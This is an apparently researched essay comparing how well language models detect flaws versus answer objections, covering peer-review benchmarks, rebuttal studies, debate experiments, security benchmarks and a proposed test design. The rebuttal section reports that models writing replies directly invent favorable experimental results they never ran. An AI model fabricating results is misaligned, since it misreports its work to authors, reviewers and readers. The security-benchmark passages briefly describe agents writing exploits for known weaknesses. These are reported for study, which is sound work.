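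Outside checking still matters after a model has finished. OpenAI at first thought its answer to one of the First Proof problems was probably correct, but changed its mind after seeing the official commentary and other people's analysis. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that physicists chosen by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version of another AI-made proof while its 1,147 written pages remained unreleased.

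The third explanation, that people grade open tasks more severely, is partly true. Fable 5.2 met 82% of Epoch's requirements and still failed every task, while OpenAI's model is considered a great success even though it made no reported progress on about 90% of its problems. Most of the OpenAI model's failures did no harm, because nobody had to use the results, but an employee who hands in a report with a serious mistake creates work for someone else.

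But severe grading doesn't explain the specific defects. Setting a token limit that ruins 22% of an experiment's runs is a mistake by any standard, and so is presenting repeated runs as an improvement. The second explanation accounts for more of the evidence than the other two, and the grading probably makes the gap look larger than it is.

### What a posed problem supplies

Most of these tasks fall somewhere between answering an objection and starting from nothing.

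| Work | Who set the goal | Who chose the approach | How people judge the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Riemann hypothesis | Mathematicians, since 1859 | Alpöge and Claude | Lean |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | People, through the list of problems | Mostly the model | Computer checks for about 45% of papers, expert reading for the rest |
| New training method | Epoch AI | The model | A noisy score |
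| Unpublished research questions | The original authors | The agent | Expert opinion |
| Mollick's video | Mollick, very loosely | The model | Mollick's opinion |

A problem such as "Prove the Riemann hypothesis" contains a claim but no argument for or against it. The model has to find the whole line of reasoning, so the task is proactive. But the problem specifies what to prove and implies that the result is worth having, and mathematics has a strict standard for success.

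Three prompts about the Drug A trial would give a model different amounts of help. "What do these results show?" leaves the model to decide what matters. "Explain why these results don't establish that Drug A relieves back pain" gives it a goal but doesn't mention the missing control group. The objection that new back pain often clears up without treatment gives it both the goal and most of the reason. A model might do much better on the second prompt than on the first, and only slightly better again on the third.

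If so, an objection would often help mainly by setting a goal. That would explain why models can prove theorems with no opponent, yet write weak papers even when given many critical reviews. It would also mean that comparing answers to objections with open-ended analyses overstates how much models need something to argue against.

People set the goal in nearly all of these tests, so there is much less evidence about how well models choose a question. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into feasible experiments.

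## Peer review, debate and security testing

A journal referee looks for faults in a paper, and the authors answer the referee's report. Debaters present their own case and later rebut the other side's. Security engineers look for weaknesses in software and repair those that other people report. A fair comparison in any of these settings would have to score the same model both on producing new arguments or findings and on responding to supplied ones.

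One small debate experiment and one security benchmark compare how well models perform with and without something to respond to, and their results differ. In the debate experiment, human listeners found models' rebuttals about as persuasive as their openings. In the security benchmark, a coding agent repaired 90% of software weaknesses when it had a description of them but found only 12.5% without one. None of the peer-review studies below makes this comparison.

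### Finding errors in manuscripts

Peer review is a reactive task because the manuscript supplies the argument, but the referee still has to find the objections. To test how well models find them, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from typos and flipped signs to citations that reversed the cited paper's findings. Three of the models were tested with two prompts. The short one was a single sentence asking for a referee report, and the long one had 978 lines of instructions on what to check. The table gives the share of planted errors each model found.

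| Model | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, long prompt | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, long prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

The prompt made an even bigger difference to Claude Code, an agent that used Opus 4.7 and could also run programs. On the astrophysics papers, it found 28.8% of the errors with the short prompt and 61.0% with the long one. It had the same tools both times, but it wrote 21 multi-line Python scripts to check the papers when given the long prompt and none when given the short one. The warning in the mechanics tests seems to have prompted extra checks in the same way.

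GPT-5.5 did not find more errors by objecting more. On the 15 unaltered machine-learning papers, the long prompt reduced its objections from 131 to 69 and its clearly false objections from 12 to 9. The share of objections that were clearly false rose from 9% to 13% because the long prompt mostly removed general comments, which are rarely wrong. For most systems, this share was below 10%. Objections to mathematics were much less reliable. Among the leading systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

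These shares count bad objections, not sound papers that drew an objection, so they are not false-alarm rates as defined earlier. A false-alarm rate would be hard to measure here, since few real papers are free of faults. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), human researchers examined 316 mistakes that an AI checker had reported in published AI papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%). The same checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes.

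*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results across eight subjects. GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of planted errors with a single prompt, and 71.6% when a program had it review one passage at a time while keeping a running summary of the paper. The passage-by-passage system made an average of 15.8 comments on machine-learning papers that had been well received and 22.2 on ones that had not, so it can tell them apart to some extent, but it finds plenty to criticize in both. Users of a public version gave its comments 1.44 likes for every dislike, and complained mostly about false positives and nitpicks.

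As in the tests with answer keys, models had particular trouble with omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by deleting text. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak removed a statement that all measures, manipulations and exclusions were reported, along with the details of the study's pre-registration (a public record of its plan, made in advance). A careful referee would ask whether the authors had left out any results, but no system did. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and Litvak did not check how many were right.

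The benchmark by Zubeldia and colleagues excludes missing controls because it is often unclear whether a paper needed them. It would therefore not test for the flaw in the Drug A memo.

The best models of mid-2026 found about 60% to 80% of planted errors when asked for a review. These figures don't measure how often the models notice errors unprompted. Older models did far worse. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two of them found 12.1% of errors with an ordinary prompt and 22.2% when told to verify the claims of the paper under review.

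### Answering reviewers

Two studies from 2026 suggest that language models often don't write good replies to referees, at least when they write the whole reply in one step. This is some evidence that answering objections isn't easy for them.

*Defend* (Khatri and Patwardhan, 2026) gave Gemini 2.0 Flash four papers and 13 real reviews, divided into 185 segments. A model judge compared Gemini's replies with those the papers' authors had written. One score measured whether Gemini refuted a criticism where the authors had refuted it, and another measured factual correctness. Both run from 0 to 1.

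| How the model wrote the reply | Refutation | Factual correctness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole review at once | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| One segment at a time | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| One segment at a time, with the model's own labels | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| One segment at a time, with the correct labels | 0.76 | 0.74 |

The labels indicate whether a criticism is faulty, what kind of fault it has and what kind of reply it needs. The model's refutation score more than doubled when it was given the correct labels, but didn't rise when it used its own, because it was bad at assigning them. Its F1 score for deciding whether a criticism was faulty was 0.53, about what coin-tossing would give.

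This helps to explain how a model can answer a supplied objection badly. The model can see from the objection what is in dispute, but it still has to judge who is right. If it can't, it may concede a point that the authors could easily have refuted, or defend a mistake.

The jump to 0.76 probably exaggerates how much a correct verdict helps. The annotators based the labels for the kind of reply on what the authors had written, and the judge scored the model's reply against the same text, so the correct labels gave the model part of the answer. Authors are also partisan, so a reply that conceded a fair criticism would lose points if the authors had disputed it. The test covers only four papers and one model, which was already old in 2026.

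Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Paper2Rebuttal*, tested four newer models on 20 papers. When the models wrote replies directly, a model judge gave them average scores between 3.48 and 3.85 out of 5. GPT-5-mini, which had the lowest average, did fairly well on tone and clarity but scored only 2.92 for supporting its claims with evidence and 2.96 for being specific.

Nine researchers were harsher when they rated replies to reviews of their own recent submissions. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave GPT-5-mini's direct replies 2.64 for covering the reviewer's points, 2.30 for faithfulness and argument, and 2.39 for practical use. Authors can readily notice when a reply misdescribes their experiments, which may be why faithfulness and argument got the lowest mark.

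Ma and colleagues also describe a worse problem, which is that models that write replies directly tend to invent experimental results. Reviewers often ask for a new experiment, and authors who want their paper accepted often run it and report the result. A model trained on such replies can learn that a good answer to "Have you tried this on a larger dataset?" contains favorable numbers, and it can produce them without running the experiment. The judge scored nine qualities, but the number of invented results was not one of them, so the scores don't measure how often this happens.

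Their solution is a system that splits the review into separate concerns, gathers evidence for each and plans the reply before writing it. If a reviewer asks for a new experiment, the system lists it as a task for the authors and can leave a placeholder in the draft, but it isn't allowed to write results. The same nine researchers scored GPT-5-mini's replies between 3.88 and 3.97 when it worked this way, and between 2.30 and 2.64 when it replied directly. The model and the objections were the same, so a poor direct reply doesn't mean the model was incapable of a better one.

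### Why patent rebuttals look easier

GPT-5-mini wrote the best patent rebuttals in PatRe, where its average score from the model judge was 91% of the way up the scale. In Ma and colleagues' study, its average score from the judge was 3.48 on a scale from 0 to 5, or 70% of the way up. Its human ratings were also lower in that study, at 36% of the way up the scale compared with 65% in PatRe. The two studies used different raters and rubrics, so these percentages don't measure the difference in difficulty. But the order of the models also depends on the setting, since DeepSeek-V3.2 scored lower than GPT-5-mini on patents with both the model judge and the human raters, but slightly higher in Ma and colleagues' study.

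A patent attorney replying to an examiner should have an easier task than an author replying to a referee. The attorney mostly argues about what a few supplied documents disclose, so the facts are already available. If the examiner is right, the attorney can fix the problem by narrowing the claim in the reply. An author can promise to revise a paper, but can't supply missing data by rewording it. If a referee pointed out that new back pain often clears up without treatment, the makers of Drug A would have to admit that their trial had no control group, or run another trial. A model writing their reply could admit the flaw, but that wouldn't resolve the objection, and the model couldn't run the new trial.

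The cases also differed. The applicants in PatRe eventually overcame every rejection, whereas Ma and colleagues deliberately included exchanges in which the authors' real reply had not satisfied the reviewer.

A specific but mistaken reply can score well for soundness in PatRe. In contrast, Khatri and Patwardhan's judge checks whether a reply is true and whether it refutes the right criticisms.

### Models that appear on both sides

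Two models from Ma and colleagues' study were also tested on error detection. Gemini 3 Flash had the best average for direct replies, 3.85 out of 5, but caught only 36 of Litvak's 100 planted errors. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 3.82 for its replies and found 31.4% of Nguyen and colleagues' planted errors with a single prompt.

The scores don't establish whether the two models are better at answering criticism than at finding it, because they are not on a common scale and the tests used different papers. The researchers who rated replies about their own work gave Gemini 3 Flash only about 2.8 out of 5. These results are compatible with a model being better at answering criticism, equally good at both tasks, or bad at both.

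Researchers usually study writing reviews and writing rebuttals separately. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*, a survey of the field by Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), treats them as different tasks with their own methods and datasets. This separation may be why matched comparisons are hard to find.

### Openings and rebuttals in debate

Debate allows a closer comparison, because listeners can rate a debater's opening and rebuttal on the same scale. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025) collected such ratings in *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters*, which tested a new system, TreeDebater, against an older one, Agent4Debate. Each side had four minutes for an opening, four for a rebuttal and two for a closing statement.

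The systems debated four motions when they ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash and seven when they ran on DeepSeek-V3. They debated each motion twice, swapping sides, and three people rated the persuasiveness of every stage of each debate. The table gives the average ratings for openings and rebuttals.

| System | Model | Opening | Rebuttal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent4Debate | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.96 | 2.92 |
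| TreeDebater | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.60 | 3.58 |
| Agent4Debate | DeepSeek-V3 | 3.73 | 3.81 |
| TreeDebater | DeepSeek-V3 | 3.87 | 3.71 |

Openings received an average rating of 3.54 and rebuttals 3.51, so answering an opponent gave these models no visible advantage. But listeners who disliked a debater's opening were also more critical of what followed, which would tend to make a debater's ratings similar across stages.

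A separate test partly avoids this problem. Participants heard the debate up to a given speech, then rated two versions of that speech, one from each system. Across both systems and both models, openings averaged 3.65 and rebuttals 3.76. The difference is small, and each of the underlying averages comes from only about ten comparisons. Most participants also gave a 3 or a 4, which limits how far the averages could differ.

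These ratings measure persuasion, so they can't show whether a rebuttal addressed the real weakness in the other side's case. But they are evidence against the idea that models become noticeably more persuasive when they have an opponent.

An opening from TreeDebater is also less proactive than it looks. Before the debate, the system imagines how an opponent could attack each of its claims, how it could reply, and so on. It then calculates the strength of an argument x as

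f_k(x) = f_0(x) − γ × max f_{k−1}(y)

where f_0 is the argument's initial score, y is any of the counterarguments to x, k is the number of further replies considered, and γ is a discount. Suppose γ is 0.5 and a claim with an initial score of 0.8 faces one counterargument with a score of 0.6. Looking one reply ahead, the claim's strength is 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. If there is a good answer to that counterargument, with a score of 0.8, the counterargument's strength falls to 0.2 and the claim's rises to 0.7.

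TreeDebater therefore generates objections that a real opponent has not yet made. In the test of single speeches, its average rating was 0.34 higher than Agent4Debate's for openings but only 0.09 higher for rebuttals. This is consistent with generated objections helping most when there are no real ones. But TreeDebater also revises its speeches for a simulated audience and controls their length, which could explain the difference, and the samples are so small that it could also be chance.

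### The advantage of speaking first

A debater who speaks second can respond to an argument the opponent has already made. If responding made models much more persuasive, the second speaker should tend to win, but most of the evidence suggests otherwise.

In the test of single speeches, the side in favor of the motion always spoke first. Its openings averaged 3.77 and the other side's 3.52, although the second speaker had already heard the first. Some of these motions may be easier to argue for than against, which could explain the gap. *Beyond Inefficiency* (2026), a study of uncivil debates between model agents, separates the effect of speaking order from the effect of side. The agent that spoke first won between 58% and 69% of the time, depending on the model and the side it was arguing for.

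Human judges showed a similar bias in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026). They picked the correct side 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The gap was wider, at 75% against 32%, in debates where the experimenters had not deliberately introduced a bias. *When Order Matters* (2026) reports that when several models discuss a question in turn, a strong model has more influence and the group's final answer is more accurate if the strong model speaks first rather than last.

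These results partly reflect how the audience judges arguments. People and models may give too much weight to the first argument, which could hide a real improvement in the second speaker's arguments. The experiments show only that any such improvement is too small to overcome the disadvantage of going second.

Rebuttals may also matter less to the verdict than the first objection. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares full debates with debates that stop after the openings. In the pairings where debate improved a weaker model's verdicts, the critic's opening message accounted for the whole improvement. The judge reached the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time.

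### Finding and repairing software weaknesses

Security testing provides the largest gap between finding a problem and responding to one. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, collected 40 weaknesses in 25 real software systems, for each of which an outside expert had earned a reward. They gave agents three tasks:

- **Detect:** find a weakness without a description of it, and write a program that demonstrates it.
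- **Exploit:** write such a program for a weakness that the prompt describes.
- **Patch:** repair a weakness that the prompt describes.

With up to three attempts at each task, OpenAI's Codex agent running the model o3-high succeeded at 12.5% of the Detect tasks, 47.5% of the Exploit tasks and 90% of the Patch tasks. All three kinds of task used the same systems, so the comparison is matched for both agent and system.

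But Detect and Patch differ in more than the description. Detect also requires a working demonstration, which this agent often failed to produce even when it had the description. Supplying the description while still requiring a demonstration adds 35 points (from 12.5% to 47.5%), and requiring a repair instead of a demonstration adds the other 42.5. By this reckoning, the description accounts for less than half of the 77.5-point gap.

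The split between Detect and Exploit is rough, because Exploit requires one particular result, while Detect accepts any known weakness in that version of the software. Zhang and colleagues also varied how much information agents received when they had to write a demonstration, and the agents did better with more. That comparison is fairer, since the required output stays the same.

The Patch scores may overstate how often agents repair weaknesses. A repair counts as successful if the software still works and one known demonstration of the weakness no longer does, so a narrow fix could pass without removing the whole weakness. The scores also depend heavily on the tools around the model. Zhang and colleagues also ran o3-high in one of their five custom agents, none of which repaired more than 60% of the weaknesses. These custom agents were about as good at Exploit as at Patch.

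EVMbench, a later benchmark, covers smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes tests of detection, repair and exploitation built from 117 known weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best detection score, 45.6%, while GPT-5.3-Codex repaired 41.5%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. The two scores aren't directly comparable because they come from different models and, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench to test AI agents on smart contracts*, the repair test uses a smaller set of weaknesses than the detection test.

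On these figures, repair looks about as hard as detection, yet *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) quotes the original researchers' conclusion that discovery is the main bottleneck. Both could be true, because an agent in the EVMbench repair test may have to find a weakness before it can fix it. BountyBench gives the agent a description of the weakness it has to repair, but OpenAI's summary of the EVMbench repair test mentions no such description.

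OpenAI also found that agents sometimes stopped after finding one weakness instead of checking the rest of the code, much as models stopped too early when listing words that fit a rule. The agents did best at exploitation, where the goal was explicit and they could keep trying until they reached it.

EVMbench can't provide a false-alarm rate because, when an agent reports a weakness that the human auditors did not, OpenAI has no reliable way to tell whether the auditors missed it or the agent was wrong. OpenZeppelin (2026), a security company, also found errors in the answer key, including at least four weaknesses labeled high-severity that nobody could exploit in practice. Four out of 117 weaknesses would change a detection score by at most 3.4 percentage points.

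All these scores come from models released in 2025 or early 2026, so they can't show whether the models of late 2026 have closed the gap between detection and repair. Progress was already fast during that period. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% on the exploitation test in February 2026, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released just over six months earlier.

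## Designing a test that isolates the gap

Most of the experiments so far changed something else along with the help the model received. BountyBench changed both what the agents knew and what they had to produce, and PatRe's two tasks had different rubrics. The test proposed earlier for cases like Drug A and Drug B, run with and without an attached argument, avoids both problems. Adding more levels of help would also show which kind matters.

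### One case at five levels of help

The test can use the Drug A trial. In every version, the model first gets the facts of the trial and last gets the question "What can the company conclude about Drug A, and why?" The tester changes only what comes between them.

| Level | What the tester adds to the facts |
| --- | --- |
| No argument | Nothing |
| Argument | The company's memo |
| Instruction | The memo, with a request to check it for errors |
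| Location | The memo, with its last sentence marked as the one to check |
| Objection | The memo, with the objection that new back pain often clears up without treatment |

The question makes sense with or without the memo, and its wording doesn't hint that anything is wrong. A model that treats the drug's effect as established in its reply has missed the flaw.

Half the cases should be sound, and the simplest way to get them is to write a sound version of each flawed argument. In the sound version of the Drug A memo, 60 more patients, chosen at random, took a placebo, and only 20 of them improved. A model could get both versions right just by checking for a control group, so the set also needs cases like Drug B, which has no control group and doesn't need one.

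The sound memos should also come with marked sentences and plausible but mistaken objections, such as that sixty patients per group are too few to show an effect of this size. Otherwise a model could tell that a memo is flawed just from the presence of a mark or an objection. Some flawed memos should get a mistaken objection too, so that a model can't succeed only by judging the objection.

The test set should contain both omissions and wrong statements, with separate results for each, because a change in the proportion of omissions could otherwise look like a change in the model's ability. In *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026), a model-based checker caught 86% to 91% of the flaws in evidence that was present, but only 45% of the omissions.

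The tester can vary the author independently by presenting the memo as the user's work, a colleague's or the model's own. The final question should always come in a new message after the memo, which avoids the problem in Tsui's experiment, where the label and the position changed together. The first level has no memo to attribute, so the full design has 1 + 4 × 3 = 13 conditions, or 5,200 replies with 200 flawed and 200 sound cases. Each reply needs a new session, and the conditions should run in random order over the same period in case the host changes the model partway through.

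### One list of points

Before anyone sees a reply, experts agree on a short list of points for each case. For the Drug A memo, the points might be that the trial had no comparison group, that the patients might have improved anyway, and that the results therefore don't establish that the drug works. The objection reveals the second point, so a comparison across all five levels should use only the first and third.

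A reply may also find a real flaw that the experts didn't list. *Tampered ML* (2026), a test of how well models judge machine-learning research, has separate grading labels for the planted flaw, the right detail with the wrong reason, and a different but valid flaw. Under its grading instructions, mentioning the same dataset or metric isn't enough to count as a match. If a reply makes a valid new point, the experts can add it to the list and regrade every condition.

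### More hits from a lower threshold

Suppose a model sees 100 flawed and 100 sound arguments and, when asked an open question, objects to 40 of the flawed ones and 5 of the sound ones. When told to "Find the flaw", it objects to 80 of the flawed ones and 40 of the sound ones.

Sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), calculated as before from the hit and false-alarm rates. The criterion, c, puts a number on response bias, with lower values for a model that objects more readily:

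c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

For the open question, d′ = −0.253 + 1.645 = 1.392. For "Find the flaw", d′ = 0.842 + 0.253 = 1.095.

| Prompt | Hits | False alarms | Correct verdicts | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open question | 40 | 5 | 135 of 200 | 1.39 | 0.95 |
| "Find the flaw" | 80 | 40 | 140 of 200 | 1.10 | −0.29 |

The hit rate doubles and the number of correct verdicts rises slightly, but sensitivity falls from about 1.39 to 1.10. The apparent gain comes from a lower threshold for objecting. If the model had kept its original sensitivity and still objected to 40 sound arguments, it would have caught 87 flawed ones instead of 80.

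The fall in sensitivity could be due to chance. If we treat the two conditions as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is about 0.31, roughly the size of the fall. So we have no evidence here that the instruction improved the model's judgment, but we can't conclude that the instruction made it worse.

The formula also assumes that the evidence varies equally for flawed and sound arguments. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* examined 11 datasets of people doing visual detection tasks. On average, d′ was 36% higher than a measure that allows for unequal variation, and the overstatement was larger for people with stricter thresholds. If the same is true of models, the 1.39 is probably more inflated than the 1.10.

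A tester can check whether the theory fits a particular model by changing something that should affect only the model's threshold. In *Represented but misread* (2026), which tests whether models can recognize AI-written text, some prompts say that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts come from AI. A tester could similarly vary the share of memos that the prompt says are flawed. If d′ changes a lot as a result, the tester can't safely use it to compare prompts on that model.

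Prompts often change a model's threshold more than its sensitivity. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts. Every model refused more readily when the prompt stressed refusing rather than answering, and the average threshold (the criterion) fell from 0.553 to 0.302. The prompts had smaller and less consistent effects on sensitivity.

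Accuracy alone can hide such differences. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe two models with balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64 on a test of when to use a tool. One rarely used the tool even when it should have, and the other used it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have. The researchers also reversed the wording of their yes-or-no questions, so that "No" meant "act", and found that the answers of four of 16 models mostly reflected a bias toward the word "No". A tester who wants one-word verdicts should therefore ask both "Is this argument sound?" and "Is this argument flawed?"

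### When sensitivity does rise

Now suppose the instruction to find the flaw raises hits from 40 to 80 but false alarms only from 5 to 8. Then d′ rises from 1.39 to 0.842 + 1.405 = 2.25. The rise of 0.86 is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The instruction has probably led the model to run a check it had been skipping.

The results in *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) show both patterns. The researchers asked a model to find errors in explanations of moral judgments about pictures, after removing a necessary step from some of the explanations. The last column gives d′, calculated from their rates.

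| Prompt | Omissions caught | False alarms on sound explanations | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asks whether there is an error | 31% | 20% | 0.35 |
| Defines three types of error, including omissions | 79% | 20% | 1.65 |
| Also says to look for a missing premise | 90% | 50% | 1.28 |

The definitions greatly improved the model's ability to detect omissions. The further instruction produced more hits, but so many more false alarms that sensitivity fell. It also cut the model's detection of contradictions from 98% to 82%. A test with only flawed explanations would have ranked the last prompt best for omissions.

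### Whose objection is it?

An objection gives the model something to respond to, but it also reveals part of the answer. To separate these effects, a tester can change who writes the objection. In one version, the model gets an objection it wrote in an earlier session after reading the same memo. In the other two, the objection comes from another model or from an expert. All three objections should be about the same length and have the same label, such as "A reader objects". All three sources should also write the best objections they can to the sound memos.

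The model's own objection contains nothing the model couldn't have produced, so if it helps, the cause must be either having something to answer or the extra time spent on the memo. A control that gives the model its own summary of the memo instead can distinguish the two.

Here are two sets of invented results, as the share of correct verdicts over flawed and sound memos together.

| What comes with the memo | First set | Second set |
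| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's own summary | 50% | 50% |
| The model's own objection | 53% | 72% |
| Another model's objection | 62% | 74% |
| An expert's objection | 78% | 78% |

The expert's objection adds 28 points in each set. In the first set, 25 of those points depend on content that the model did not produce itself. In the second, the model gets 22 of the 28 points from its own objection, so it evidently could find most of the problems, but only when prompted to look for them.

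Nobody seems to have published this comparison. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reports a smaller one, which tested how often a challenge makes a model abandon a correct answer. Asking "Are you sure?" made GPT-5.2 abandon four of the 20 correct answers in the sample, while a critique of the reasoning rarely made any model do so. A model may take "Are you sure?" as a sign that its answer is wrong, so the question is a poor stand-in for an objection without content.

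### Detection times quality

In ordinary use, a model has to notice a flaw before it can deal with it. If it can't succeed without noticing, then

P(success) = P(detects the flaw) × P(success, given that it detects the flaw).

*MMPCBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores models on flawed questions about images by multiplying the detection rate by the average quality of the diagnosis and remedy in the detected cases. GPT-5.1 detected 31.7% of the flaws and scored about 0.935 for quality, so its overall score was 0.317 × 0.935 = 0.296. Perfect responses to the flaws it detected would have raised this only to 0.317. Qwen3-VL-235B had a lower quality score, 0.79, but detected 60.0% of the flaws and scored 0.474 overall.

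A high detection rate can also come from a low threshold for objecting. On 639 pairs of flawed and valid questions, Qwen3-VL-235B objected to 58.8% of the flawed ones and 18.8% of the valid ones, while Gemini 3 Pro objected to 38.3% and 1.25%. Their d′ values, which measure how well each model tells flawed questions from valid ones, are about 1.11 and 1.94, so Qwen was worse at this despite its better overall score.

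As in RPCBench, the quality score covers only the flaws that the model detects, so the objection level is needed to measure how well it would handle the ones it misses. Suppose a model detects 40 of 100 flaws and handles 36 of those well, for a quality score of 0.9. When given a correct objection for every flaw, it handles 70 well. If those 70 include the same 36, it handled only 34 of the 60 flaws it had missed, or 57%. Perfect detection would then raise its success rate to about 70%, not the 90% that the quality score suggests.

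### Judges and human checks

A model judge will have to grade most of the 5,200 replies. It should come from a different family than the model it scores, or be one of several judges. Li and colleagues used a panel of three and found that leaving out judges from a model's own family barely changed the ranking. They also had three graduate students grade 180 of the replies in their study. The panel agreed with the students' majority verdict 88% of the time on whether a reply had detected the flaw, but only 75% on the diagnosis and 73% on the remedy.

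Even unbiased mistakes by a judge make a gap look smaller. If the judge classifies both hits and misses correctly 88% of the time, it will measure a true difference of 10 points as (0.88 − 0.12) × 10 = 7.6 points. Mistakes do more harm if they depend on the level of help, for example if the judge gives extra credit to any reply that mentions an objection. Human reviewers should therefore check equal numbers of replies from every level, without knowing which level each came from. To keep the level hidden, the prompt can ask for a conclusion that stands alone and doesn't refer to earlier messages.

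### How many cases

The same cases appear in every condition, so the analysis should compare each case's results across conditions. If hits rise from 40 to 80, for example, 45 arguments might change from a miss to a hit and five from a hit to a miss. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only those 50. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* recommends the "mid-p" version, which needs fewer pairs than the exact version that Yang and Wang used in their mechanics study.

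For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of cases is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / δ²

where v is the variance of the difference between a case's two scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two models answer the same questions, v is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. Two prompts for one model may behave similarly. At p = 0.5, a 10-point difference then needs 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196 cases.

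*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses larger variances as an illustration, which would raise the number of cases needed to detect a 10-point difference from 196 to about 350. Averaging ten replies to each case would reduce that to about 113, because much of the variation comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. A reasonable plan is 200 to 350 flawed cases and as many sound ones, since false alarms must be measured as precisely as hits. The judge's mistakes also increase the number of cases needed. If they shrink a 10-point difference to 7.6 points, the 196 cases become about 340.

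Small test sets give only a rough estimate of sensitivity. In an example from *The conditional approach to evaluating detection performance*, an observer gets ten hits in 14 trials and four false alarms in another 14, which gives a d′ of 1.13 with a standard error of 0.50.

These sample sizes assume independent cases. Twenty memos made from one template are not independent tests, and Miller found that allowing for such groups can triple the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. It also describes a check that compares two samples from the same model under the same condition. If the check finds a difference, something is wrong with the analysis.

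Thirteen conditions allow 78 pairwise comparisons, and several would look significant by chance. The tester should choose which comparisons matter in advance and correct for how many there are.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Results that would support it | Results that would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scoring | The gap shrinks or disappears when one list of points grades every level | The gap stays the same size |
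| Framing | The instruction to check raises d′, and further help adds little | The instruction raises hits and false alarms together, with no rise in d′ |
| Location | Marking the sentence raises d′ well above the level reached with the instruction | Marking the sentence adds nothing |
| Conversational role | With equal help, d′ is higher when the memo is the user's than when it is the model's | The label makes no difference once the position is the same |
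| Judging versus producing | An argument or objection raises d′, and an expert's objection helps much more than the model's own | The model's own objection helps as much as the expert's |

More than one explanation may be right, and they may interact. For example, the author's label might matter a great deal when nobody asks for a check but hardly at all when somebody does. For this reason, the tester should report the actual rates as well as any ratio like Tsui's blind spot.

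Giving the model the memo could also lower its sensitivity, if the model accepts the company's conclusion. That result would be evidence against the idea that models do better with something to respond to.

### What a user can do

If the gap comes from scoring, the model has no special weakness to work around. Users should check its rebuttals as strictly as its critiques, because the rebuttals may have scored high only for addressing every point.

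If an instruction to check raises sensitivity, the user should include one routinely and make "this is flawed" an acceptable answer. If it only lowers the threshold for reporting a flaw, the decision depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that 10 of 100 memos are flawed and the first set of invented rates above applies. A model asked the open question catches four of the flawed memos, with about 4.5 false alarms. A model told to "find the flaw" catches eight, with 36 false alarms. The instruction is then worth using only if missing a flaw is more than about eight times as bad as raising a false alarm.

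If the model has trouble locating errors, a user who suspects a passage can point to it. A user with no particular passage in mind can ask the model to examine each step separately, though false alarms will add up over a long text. If it matters whether the text appears as the model's turn or the user's, the user can paste the model's draft into a new session and ask for a review there.

If models judge objections better than they produce them, a separate pass can write several objections before the model drafts its answer. Another pass should then discard the bad ones, since most objections a model could raise will be wrong. Giving the model its own objection in the test tries this method directly. If only an expert's objection helps, the model's own will achieve little, and the user will need a specialist or a checklist of common omissions.
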